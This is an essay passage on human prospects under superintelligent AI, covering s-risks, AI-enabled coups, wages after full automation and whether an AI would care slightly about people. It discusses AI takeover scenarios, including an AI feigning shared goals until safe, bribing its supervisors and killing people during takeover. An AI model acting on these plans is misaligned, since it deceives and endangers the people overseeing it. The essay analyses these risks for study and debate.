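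But designers don't choose goals at random. Many of them will try to build a machine that cares about people, and a small mistake in such a machine could do more harm than a large one. Suppose its formula, *V*, scores every possible future by how good it is for people. A future in which everyone flourishes scores 100, one with no people scores 0, and one in which everyone is in torment scores −100. If a programming error makes the machine maximise −*V*, it will aim for torment, and it will be as good at producing torment as it would have been at helping people flourish. An unrelated goal would probably have led to a score of about 0.

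Sotala and Gloor report a remedy from Yudkowsky, which is to build machines whose goals never contain a full description of human values. If a machine's only goal was to build good bridges, reversing it might produce bad bridges, but the goal would contain no information about what people dread most. However, this remedy would rule out Yudkowsky's own earlier proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which requires a machine to work out what humanity wants. Designers who want the best outcome may therefore have to build a machine whose goal, if reversed, could produce the worst one.

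### Why tyrants need people

Human dictators can't rule alone. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that they rely on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. This gives their subjects some leverage. If a dictator had ruled Ruth's city when she drove a bus, he would have needed the buses to get workers to his arms factories. He could have shot a few striking drivers, but he couldn't have shot them all and kept the buses running, and he would have needed somebody willing to do the shooting.

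A hostile superintelligence with its own robots would not have this weakness. Gloor thinks its helpers would more plausibly be other AIs, designed for their tasks, than enslaved humans. Enslaved people have had some leverage because they could make their owners lose money by working slowly, breaking tools or running away. Humans would lack even that leverage against a superintelligence that didn't need their work.

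So people could not withhold anything a hostile superintelligence needed, and it would have no goodwill to protect them in the absence of that leverage. It could kill them or keep them alive, and they would have no influence over which.

### Victims, hostages and playthings

A hostile machine might still have a use for people if it wanted them to suffer. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is the best-known example. A military supercomputer called AM becomes conscious and kills almost all of humanity. It hates people because they gave it the power to think but nothing to do with it. It keeps five people alive inside itself to torture them. According to LitCharts' guide, the story begins in their 109th year there.

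AM's prisoners have survived, but they don't live well, direct their own lives or have any say over AM. It is harder to decide whether they have a needed role. They make a long journey to find canned food, then have nothing to open the cans with. Their effort produces the despair AM wants. No robot could replace them, because AM hates humans in particular, just as no machine could bake the cake Ben wanted from Ann.

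But Ann can refuse to bake, leaving Ben to go without, whereas AM's prisoners can withhold their suffering only by dying. Ted, the narrator, realises this near the end. He and Ellen kill the other three, and then he kills her. AM can't bring them back. It turns Ted into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself, and leaves his mind intact. People usually value being needed because it gives them some standing with whoever needs them. AM now needs Ted more than ever, since he is the last human it has, but he has no such standing because he can do nothing.

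Hostages would be slightly better off. If the superintelligence held Ruth to threaten a rival that cared about her, it would have a reason to keep her unharmed until the rival refused its demands. Her safety would depend on a negotiation she had no part in. The superintelligence might not need her for long, because if the rival also cared about simulated minds, it could create some and threaten those instead.

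Playthings would more probably belong to humans than to a hostile superintelligence. Sotala and Gloor describe future games with huge numbers of conscious characters who exist only for players to hurt. In today's games, a player may kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If each opponent could suffer, a popular game might contain many more victims than players.

### When it would be better to be ignored

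An indifferent superintelligence might kill Ruth, but it would have no reason to make her death slow. One that wanted her to suffer would have reason to heal her injuries, keep her alive and stop her from getting used to her situation.

Many people think some lives are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom said it would be worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. The patients were predicting how they would feel, and people often cope better than they expect. Sotala and Gloor also describe a mother living in a slum who had lost two daughters but still took pleasure in her marriage and in her son's upcoming job at a bakery. A superintelligence whose goal was to make her miserable could take those pleasures away.

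Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the possibility of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. If computers can run conscious minds, one estimate they cite allows for 10²⁵ minds around a single star. If one in a billion of those lived in torment, there would be 10¹⁶ victims, more than 80,000 times the number of humans ever born.

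Such a future could still contain far more happy lives than miserable ones. Classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness against suffering, might accept this much torment if even more happiness could not be created without it. They would not accept a history in which miserable lives outnumbered happy ones. People who believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject both futures.

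Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but give no figures for either. They describe several ways vast suffering could come about, which shows that it is possible but not that it is as likely as extinction. Gloor adds that even rare outcomes may matter most, just as a few very large wars account for most war deaths. A future with a one-in-a-thousand chance but a million times as much suffering as a typical one would contribute about a thousand times as much to the expected total.

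An indifferent superintelligence could also cause much of this suffering. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes intended suffering from suffering that is a side effect or has natural causes. An indifferent superintelligence might build workers that feel pain because pain is an efficient way to control them, or run simulations of evolution that reproduce the suffering of wild animals. Most of the victims would not be human. The workers would have a needed role in the strict sense, like Ruth hauling cable under orders.

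Sotala and Gloor also report a more hopeful argument, that people who cause suffering are mostly "not evil, just lazy". Farmers keep animals in terrible conditions because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. An indifferent machine would likewise stop using pain once it found something that worked better. The argument does not apply to a machine or ruler whose goal is to cause pain.

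### While the machine is still weak

A hostile superintelligence might not need people, but the weaker system it grew from probably would. Gloor suggests that such a system could bribe someone on the team that supervised it, offer a foreign government power in return for resources, or send instructions to employees who thought they were working for a human. Those people would have a necessary role, and they would have leverage because any of them could refuse or tell somebody.

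Many of them wouldn't know they had this leverage. Gloor expects an AI in this position to pretend to share its makers' goals until it can safely stop, so some of its most useful accomplices might believe they were helping a benevolent machine. Their role would end when the AI could build and run everything it needed by itself, which would happen sooner if the economy was already largely automated. Like anyone who made a deal with a weak AI, they couldn't rely on a reward afterwards.

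### When a few people command it

A superintelligence that obeyed a small group would leave that group with an enormous role. Forethought argues that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. Democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to do the same. Machines could remove this protection in three ways. A leader might insist that government and military AI obey him personally. The head of an AI company might build systems secretly loyal to him. Or a few insiders might keep the most capable systems and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

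*AI-enabled coups*, a post introducing the report, calls the danger of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* argues that as AI with strong hacking abilities spreads, fewer people are needed to cause serious political disruption.

The group might soon shrink. A general who helped a leader seize power would be indispensable only until the coup succeeded. The leader could then replace him with a machine, just as he could replace striking workers and civil servants who sided with protesters. Anyone asked to join such a plot therefore has a selfish reason to refuse. Forethought thinks that even powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who would end up in power.

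Forethought calls people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders a crucial check on power throughout history. To preserve a similar check, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup, and have it refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. That last safeguard is in tension with the ideal of human command, because the AI could also refuse orders from a legitimate government. But without some such safeguard, replacing soldiers with AI would remove the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse orders.

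If a coup succeeded, the ruler would have the final say and could live however he liked. Everyone else's role would depend on his character. Under a kind ruler, they would be in the position of Sparrow's pets, and under a sadist they might become playthings. A narcissist might want them as an audience. Althaus and Baumann note that most dictators have devoted huge resources to personality cults, and a ruler who craved admiration might not be satisfied by praise from obedient machines. Ruth's job could then be to cheer at parades. Unless his machines learned to alter her mind, she would have a little leverage, because he couldn't make her admire him sincerely by ordering it.

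The ruler's own position would be secure only if the machines were obedient. Forethought warns that people might stage a coup with AI systems without realizing that the systems were only pretending to share their aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves and no longer needed the ruler either.

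## Whether humans could earn a place through work and trade

A superintelligence with no interest in people might still pay them for work. The usual argument for this is Ricardo's result about comparative advantage. Humans would always be less bad at some jobs than at others, and they could sell that work. The result is correct, but it doesn't imply that the weaker party can live on what it earns, or that the stronger party will prefer buying to taking.

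### How the weaker party gains

Yudkowsky explains the result with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, before attacking how people use it. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia makes both faster.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
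| What it makes with trade | 15 hot dogs, 60 buns | 45 hot dogs |
| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Sylvania swaps 15 of its hot dogs for 30 buns. Both countries get the food they wanted with less work.

Freedonia and Sylvania both gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5. Any price between those two figures leaves both countries better off, and here the price is two buns. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, the same price would still benefit both.

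### When taking pays better than trading

The calculation compares trading with being left alone, but Freedonia might also be able to seize Sylvania's fields. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to pay people whom they can force to work or whose resources they can take. Yudkowsky adds that the theorem assumes everyone stays alive. In the example, the Sylvanians make hot dogs whether or not their share of the food is enough to live on.

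European colonists in North America bought large quantities of furs and deerskins from the people already living there, and Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, a kind of shell bead, as money. Both sides could gain from this trade, but the colonists still took most of the land. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the colonists than the land was.

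A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference could be. Ruth's body runs on about 100 watts. Suppose she owns a small farm that grows just enough food to supply that energy, and a machine could do her work on 10 watts. Hiring her would save a superintelligence those 10 watts.

| What the superintelligence does | What it gains |
|---|---|
| Leaves Ruth alone | Nothing |
| Buys her work for 9 watts | 1 watt |
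| Makes her work for nothing | 10 watts |
| Takes the energy that feeds her | 100 watts |

Ricardo is right that both sides gain from the second option, since Ruth now has 109 watts. But the superintelligence gains a hundred times as much by taking the farm's energy, which is enough to run ten machines that each do as much work as she did. The real difference would probably be greater, because crops turn roughly 1% or less of sunlight into food, while a good solar panel turns about 20% into electricity.

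If Ruth had no farm, she could still find work, but an employer who could run the machine instead would pay her at most 10 watts, a tenth of what she needs to live.

The example leaves out the resources needed to build the machines and seize the farm. If Ruth and her neighbours could make seizure take more than 99 watts, the superintelligence would do better to trade. But their ability to resist would then be protecting them, and the trade would follow from it.

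### What happened to horses

Horses could still do useful work after cars and tractors arrived. The economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted on the web page *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below two million by 1924. He says there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay for their feed".

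Horses were expensive to feed. Access' *Horse Power* (2007) reports one British farmer's calculation that each horse ate the produce of five acres, which could have fed six to eight people. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) thinks food mattered less than the urban land used for stables and the time people spent looking after the animals. On either account, owners could get more from those resources by using them for something else.

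Maxwell Tabarrok replies in *AGI will not make labor worthless* that people are unlikely to share this fate because they are far from perfect substitutes for AIs, can find new ways to work with machines, and will control the wealth that AI creates. His point about wealth is the strongest. Horses owned nothing, but Ruth could own shares in a robot factory and live on the dividends after her work had become worthless. The shares would protect her only while whoever controlled the robots honoured them, and an indifferent superintelligence would have no reason to do so once it could safely stop.

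### Ants that could earn their keep

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, argues that this comparison overlooks how much ants could do that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, finding leaks and chasing other insects off crops. People can't get these services by force, since killing the ants wouldn't get the work done.

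Ants could also live on the pay. Grace estimates a million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and allows $5 a day to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass. Grace guesses this is more than the crumbs that fall on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the colony could keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

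According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or what they would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a bargain for five minutes. If people could tell ants even "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden", both sides would gain. A superintelligence could talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't arise. People wouldn't need to understand most of its ideas to trade with it, because simple deals require only simple concepts.

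This is a good answer to the claim that a large difference in power rules out trade. But Grace's ants can do things that people can't, and Grace admits that humans will probably lose that advantage over AI at some point. Humans would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants and people could talk. Grace expects humans to keep "a bunch of niche uses for a while", and points out that AI might become powerful well before it can do everything humans do.

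Humans with no useful skills could still offer to move out of a superintelligence's way. This could be the last thing they have to trade, but the superintelligence would gain from the deal only if removing them would take more resources than it gave them in return. In Ruth's case, it would have to let her keep 100 watts somewhere else in exchange for moving.

### Wolves, bees and chickens

Many species benefit from living together, which biologists call mutualism, and some of these partnerships are very unequal. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and rarely attack their young, though these would be easy prey. The wolves apparently catch more rodents there and may keep other predators away from the monkeys. People could wipe out honeybees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. A superintelligence might likewise find humans worth keeping because they do something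 useful, perhaps with their senses or hands.

Some people argue that greater ability would make it easier for a superintelligence to kill humans, but also easier to cooperate with them or avoid them. They therefore see no reason to expect more killing than already occurs in nature.

This argument leaves out replacement, which greater ability also makes easier. A wolf can't build something that flushes out rodents better than a monkey does. People still need bees because nobody has made a cheaper pollinator, but a superintelligence might be able to make a cheaper substitute for any work humans do. The partnerships we see in nature today are also the ones that lasted, so they are weak evidence of how often partnerships end.

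Being useful to a stronger species does not guarantee a good life either. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them and their eggs, but most live in cramped sheds and die young.

### If computing power stays scarce

Economists mostly ask the narrower question of what would happen to wages if machines could do all human work but people and companies still owned property and traded in markets. They usually call such machines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which need not be superintelligent.

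Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but he thinks people could still have plentiful, well-paid jobs. AI runs on computing power, which will always be limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

Smith gives the example of a block of compute that could produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour. The world gets $1,000 if the AI sees the patient, but $2,200 if the doctor does and the AI does engineering instead. So the doctor should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it.

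The result depends on engineering staying valuable. If the doctor has no other useful work, the AI does more good by seeing the patient once an hour of its engineering is worth less than $800. Smith answers that a richer world will continue to have valuable work for AI, however much compute there is. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from comparative advantage, which doesn't predict how fast demand will grow.

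His argument also requires a limit that applies to AI but not to people, such as compute, since human brains don't run on chips. Energy doesn't qualify because people need it too. If more energy could easily be turned into more AI, Smith accepts that letting people starve might be profitable. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because chip factories are hard to build and partly because governments would step in. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he also called for laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land people need.

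Steve Newman objects in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a situation so different from the one it was designed for. Smith's remedy supports Newman's objection, because if people can afford food only because a law limits the machines' electricity, the law is protecting them rather than comparative advantage.

For now, compute is scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once if they used the most advanced models, compared with more than three billion human workers worldwide. But the same memory could run billions of agents using efficient open models, and the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. Smith's argument is therefore strongest for the next few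 years.

### What economists expect wages to do

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can eventually do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or advancing science, and "supplementary" if it can, as may be the case with hospitality and live performance.

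In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. If people alone did any of it, their limited numbers would hold back everything else. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays too little to be worth automating.

Wages don't fall to zero, because hiring a person saves compute that has other uses. But they can't rise above the value of the compute that would do the same work. As the supply of compute grows, labour's share of all income shrinks towards nothing. The share can be no larger than

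*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

where *H* is the compute needed to reproduce all human work and *Q* is the capacity of all computers. If each of eight billion people counts as 10¹⁸ operations a second, the top of the range Restrepo cites for a human brain, *H* is 8 × 10²⁷. He also cites an estimate that *Q* could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Labour's share would then be less than one part in 10²⁶.

A tiny share of an enormous economy can still be a good income. Restrepo argues that average wages would be at least as high as before AGI, since people could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. He admits that the argument fails if production also needs something in limited supply, such as land or energy, because the zone would have to compete with the machines for it. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI could expand their supply.

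*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models work as many small tasks, which machines take over starting with those that require the least compute. In the model, automation raises wages at first by making the economy more productive. It lowers them when it pushes too many workers into too few remaining tasks, unless investment in equipment keeps pace.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
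|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Steady, but some tasks always remain | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Sudden burst | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed resource | Steady, but some tasks always remain | Peak after about 10 years, then decline |

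A collapse here means that workers earn no more than the machines that could replace them. The last scenario is the most worrying, because wages fall even though there is always some work that only people can do. A fixed resource, such as minerals, limits how much equipment the economy can build, so automation eventually outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also find that if machines automate research and technology improves fast enough, wages can keep rising even after full automation, at least until fixed resources hold back growth.

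Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, offers a personal guess of about a one-in-three chance that within 20 years human wages will fall below what a person needs to survive, and a two-in-three chance that they will within 100. Wages could fall because machines can multiply while the supply of land stays fixed. If land's share of income is a tenth, and the number of workers (human and machine) and the amount of equipment each grow a millionfold, wages fall to about a quarter of their old level. A fourfold improvement in technology would offset this fall.

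Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for a while but not forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per unit of input by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, wages will fall towards the cost of keeping a worker going. In the past this was the cost of keeping a person alive, because starvation reduced the number of workers. If machines can replace people, wages will fall towards the cost of running a machine instead.

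These forecasts differ mainly over what will be scarce. If chips are scarce, people can sell work that saves chips. If land or energy is scarce, keeping people alive uses up what everyone wants, as keeping horses alive did.

### Having a wage, living on it and being needed

Humans might earn a wage without earning a living wage, which is enough to buy food and somewhere to sleep. They might also be paid out of kindness rather than because anyone needs their work. Comparative advantage generally supports only the claim that they could earn some wage. As Barnett says, that wage could be too low to buy enough food.

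People can also live well without a wage. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as their wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as investment returns. This is plausible for people who own something or live under a government that shares the proceeds, but many people own almost nothing.

In Restrepo's model, human workers are still useful because each one saves some compute, but the amount is trivial compared with the whole economy. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Even a strike by every human worker would then cause little disruption.

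### Work that people want from people

The "relational sector" is economist Alex Imas's name for the part of the economy where customers value having a human do the work. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas predicts that workers will move into it as AI makes other things cheap, much as 40% of American workers once moved from farms into factories and offices. Imas said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human involvement could keep its value because humans are naturally scarce.

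Fortune (2026) describes two of Imas's experiments. In one, with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product once they learned that a random group of others wouldn't be allowed to buy it. In the other, with Graelin Mandel, this premium fell sharply if AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anything made by AI could easily be copied.

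The experiments suggest that some demand for human work would survive, but *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees enough work for everyone who wants a job. The preference for humans might also weaken. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better machine because it lacked the "human touch". Korinek and Suh discuss a robot priest that makes deliberate small mistakes so that nobody realises it is a robot.

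Society could also reserve some jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges, lawmakers and priests as examples. In their model, holding back enough automation can keep wages growing indefinitely, though the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

All this demand for human work comes from other people. A villager could sell hand-knitted jumpers to her neighbours, and they could sing at her birthday party for pay, but they would all still need food. To get it, somebody in the village must own land, energy or shares in the machines. Humans could trade with one another only for as long as they kept those things.

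### While machines still need human hands

Until machines can run everything, they will depend on people to repair power lines, build chip factories and install equipment. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, argues that as long as AI needs a human judgement or physical act to finish a job, human time is the bottleneck and much of the income goes to workers. Once AI can work without them, most workers earn little. Restrepo similarly expects large but temporary wage premiums for workers whose tasks machines can't yet do.

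These workers would get high pay only if they were hard to replace. For example, a data centre might earn a million dollars an hour and stop without a technician. If only one person could restart it, she could ask for most of a million dollars. If a thousand people could restart it and competed for the job, the pay could fall to that of an ordinary electrician, even though the data centre would depend on the work just as much.

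High pay would also give companies, or the machines, a reason to automate the work sooner. The most valuable workers might be the people who build and test robots, and their work would end their own bargaining power along with everyone else's. They could refuse, but each would gain by taking the money while the others held out.

People might use this period to secure lasting protection. If humans still controlled the machines, workers could demand shares in them or laws that guarantee everyone an income. An indifferent AI's promise of the same things would be worthless once it had robots to replace the workers. Against such an AI, workers would do better to limit what it could do without them, for example by refusing to build factories that need no human staff.

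### What trade could do in each case

A benevolent superintelligence might keep trading with people because they enjoyed it or wanted to feel useful. If it paid Ruth 100 watts for work that a machine could do with 10, the other 90 would be a gift. She might prefer to receive them as wages, even though she would know that the job existed for her benefit. She would be safe because the superintelligence cared about her, and it would make sure she had enough to eat even if her work became worthless.

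The economists' models fit best where people or governments own the machines and the machines obey. Wages might collapse even then, but taxes, pensions and shares could support people who had nothing left to sell. Noah Smith says his argument assumes human ownership of AI, and he worries that AI might one day demand to own itself.

A hostile superintelligence that wanted people to suffer would trade with them only if it wanted their work more than their suffering. People could hardly rely on that, since the superintelligence could probably get the work done without them.

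Under an indifferent superintelligence, trade would be people's only protection. They would need to sell it something it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere and earn enough to live on, while keeping their land and energy. They might manage this while it still needed technicians and had few robots. As it became more capable, their work would lose value and their farms would become easier to take. Even if Ruth offered to work for nothing, it would gain ten times as much from taking the energy that fed her as from her work.

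## Whether an AI would care about people a little

Trade would protect people poorly from an indifferent superintelligence because such a machine gives their survival no weight. A machine that gave it even a tiny weight might leave people alive, since doing so could use very little of what it owned. People who agree that AI could take over the world disagree sharply about whether complete indifference is likely.

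### A hundred dollars a year

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano addressed this question in a 2023 comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* He wanted Soares to say how much a machine would gain by killing everyone. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the machine could eventually reach.

Most of what a machine would gain by not sparing people would come from saving time. If it built up its industry as fast as it could, it would ruin the climate and kill many people as a by-product, which Christiano finds more plausible than a Dyson swarm killing them. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay the machine by about a month. If three galaxies pass out of reach every year, as Ord estimates, that delay would lose it a quarter of a galaxy, or about one part in 60 billion of everything still within reach.

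The world's income is about $100 trillion a year, so a trillionth of it is $100. Christiano thinks people would happily spend much more than that on odd goals, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Human preferences are messy, with many small ones alongside the large, and he expects an AI's to be similar. It would be surprising if none of them concerned the civilisation that built it. He adds that a slight wish for people to die would matter just as much, because the AI would have so little reason to keep them alive.

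Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. He thought indifference could cause those deaths, but he considered each of three other causes more likely.

The most likely reason for AIs to kill people was war with each other. Growing a few days faster would gain almost nothing for the AIs as a group, but it might let one of them beat its rivals and take a much larger share. A fairly weak AI might also kill people during the takeover, to back up a threat or because it had no other way to be sure they weren't dangerous. Or an AI might want something that left no room for people, such as turning the Earth in particular into a data centre. It might also be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike humans.

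Soares answered that he meant his essay to show only what an indifferent AI would do. He expected one AI to get so far ahead that any fight over resources would be short. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". But he suspected it would then build its own improved version of them, which he counted as killing the originals. He said that people who love nature might similarly redesign it, if they could, so that wild animals no longer suffered.

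Christiano and Soares therefore disagree less about whether an AI would have any slight concern than about what the concern would be for.

### Later estimates

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research joined the same discussion. He first gave a 50% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill more than 99% of people, and later cut this to about 20%. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains his reasoning in more detail and warns that the numbers are speculative.

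He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It might care about them, or expect somebody else to reward it for sparing them, as in Matolcsi's bargain with possible simulators. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be impatient, or locked in a race with rivals and unable to reach an agreement with them. It might also neglect to do it, as people and organisations rarely do a good job of tiny tasks that take few resources and have nothing to do with their other work. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a chance of roughly 70% that a slight motive would exist and be enough.

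Greenblatt also allows for deaths during the takeover and for AIs that want people dead or drastically altered. Overall, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over, and puts the chance that everyone dies at 25%.

A commenter on the notes accepts the structure of this argument but puts the chance that the AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. Most of that comes from the possibility that the AI would want to trade with aliens who cared about humans. The commenter gives only a 1% chance that training would make the AI care, because training that worked well enough to produce what people would recognise as concern for them would probably also have prevented the takeover.

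This is a good reason to lower the estimate, because if an AI takes over, its training has already failed in some way. But 1% seems too low. An AI could care a little about people and still take over because it wanted power much more.

### When a billionth is a galaxy

A comment on the forum LessWrong, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring"*, questions whether an AI that cared slightly about people would make even a slight sacrifice for them. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and the AI might care a good deal more about those stars than about people.

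The commenter on Greenblatt's notes illustrates this with invented values. Suppose an AI loses 1 point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, the value of eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to spare them. But if 300 billion stars pass out of reach every year, a delay of about 14 minutes would lose it eight million. This AI would accept a ten-minute delay to spare humanity but would kill everyone to avoid waiting an hour.

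Christiano's $100 example makes this problem easy to miss because $100 is a small sum as well as a small share of humanity's $100 trillion. Once humanity has spent the rest, it has bought nearly everything it wants more than what the last $100 would buy. A machine that wanted its billionth galaxy as much as its first would never reach that point.

But a mind might give each of its preferences a separate budget instead of adding up points. Christiano describes kindness as if it worked this way, as the share of its resources that a mind devotes to helping weaker ones. Some people treat charity like this, giving 1% of their income whether they are rich or poor. An AI that budgeted a billionth of its resources for people would spend that share on them even if it amounted to a galaxy. Nobody knows which kind of mind training would produce.

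People's treatment of animals is another difficulty. Humanity spends far more than a millionth of its resources on protecting animals, but vastly more still on raising them for meat. Christiano would reply that people kill cows because they get something substantial in return. So caring a little about the weak protects them only when the stronger party has no important use for them or what they have. A mature superintelligence might have no such use, but a new one in a hurry might badly want people's land and power stations.

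Competition could also remove an AI's slight concern for people. If many AIs built their own successors, the ones that spent nothing on people might gradually outcompete the rest. Greenblatt answers that a patient AI could secure its power first and be kind afterwards, so a little kindness would hardly slow it down. He makes an exception for a race so extreme that the oceans boiled before the AIs could agree to stop, because keeping people alive would take a lot of work while the AIs were still competing.

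### Caring in the right way

Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book. They think people who hope for this confuse two ways an AI could be partly good. It could have all of humanity's values, each with a low weight, in which case it would do something nice for people after seeing to its other goals. Or it could have only some of those values, or distorted versions of them, in which case the result might be worthless to people no matter how many resources it used.

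Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second possibility with a superintelligence that shares every human value except a liking for novelty. It might work out the best possible day and make everyone relive it forever. They don't expect this to happen, since anyone skilled enough to give an AI all the other values could probably have given it that one too. They use the example to show that a mind can share nearly everything people value and still ruin their future.

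They also doubt that an AI would pick up a concern for people just because its training data often mentions one. Humans do seem to acquire values almost at random, but that may be peculiar to a tribal species sensitive to peer pressure. Even if an AI had millions of small preferences, they would affect one another. For example, most people who want to preserve wildlife would gladly get rid of parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise want to change them first.

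Suppose, though, that an AI spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways in which this could go badly:

- The AI grants any wish, within a fixed budget of energy, and gives no advice. Humanity lasts until somebody wishes for it to end.
- It governs people by the values of the 2020s, when its training began, and goes on doing so for tens of thousands of years after they have outgrown them.
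- It saves space by copying everyone's brain into a computer and leaving the copies to themselves. Whoever first learns to control the system becomes a dictator until the stars burn out.

They stress that these aren't predictions. They argue that "caring about people" covers a great many possible goals, very few of which would lead to a future people would want. Someone who hears that an AI cares a little tends to imagine a distant but decent person, who would share countless assumptions that nobody thought to mention.

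Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. In a later exchange with Soares, he said that most people trying to help a weaker species would try something else if they found that it hated their plan. They could ask the species what it wanted, so they wouldn't need a theory of its deepest wishes. Soares replied that asking might not be enough, because a creature might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something it would have refused to become at the start. But he also said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards thinking that an AI might keep people and warp them rather than kill them.

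Alternatively, the AI might want to leave people alone rather than help them. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture might learn a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't want to create humans if none existed, but it would respect the boundaries of those already here, as it would those of an intelligent species of octopus. This restraint would be easier to get right than kindness, because the AI wouldn't have to decide what was good for anyone. It would still have to decide what counted as violating a boundary, and it might not count taking all the sunlight.

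Yudkowsky and Soares make a strong case that an AI that cared about people slightly would probably not give them a wonderful future, but a weaker case that it wouldn't even keep them alive. More kinds of concern would stop a machine from killing people than would make them flourish. If an AI froze the values of the 2020s, life might become stifling, but Ruth would be alive and her grandchildren might be too.

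### Whether intelligence would bring goodness

Some people hope that a superintelligence would become good whatever its makers had done, because it would be intelligent enough to see that it should. The most famous philosophical support for this idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that every rational being has a duty to treat others as ends and never merely as means. If that is true, a machine that can work out how to take Mercury apart should also be able to work out that it mustn't kill people to do it.

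The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which implies that a machine could understand morality perfectly and not be moved by it, as a historian can explain a religion without joining it. David Hume thought reason alone could never make anyone want anything, so it would not be irrational to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Kant's followers would say that anyone who truly grasps a duty has some motive to obey it, though even Kant accepted that people often see their duty and do something else. Philosophers have argued about this for more than two centuries without settling it.

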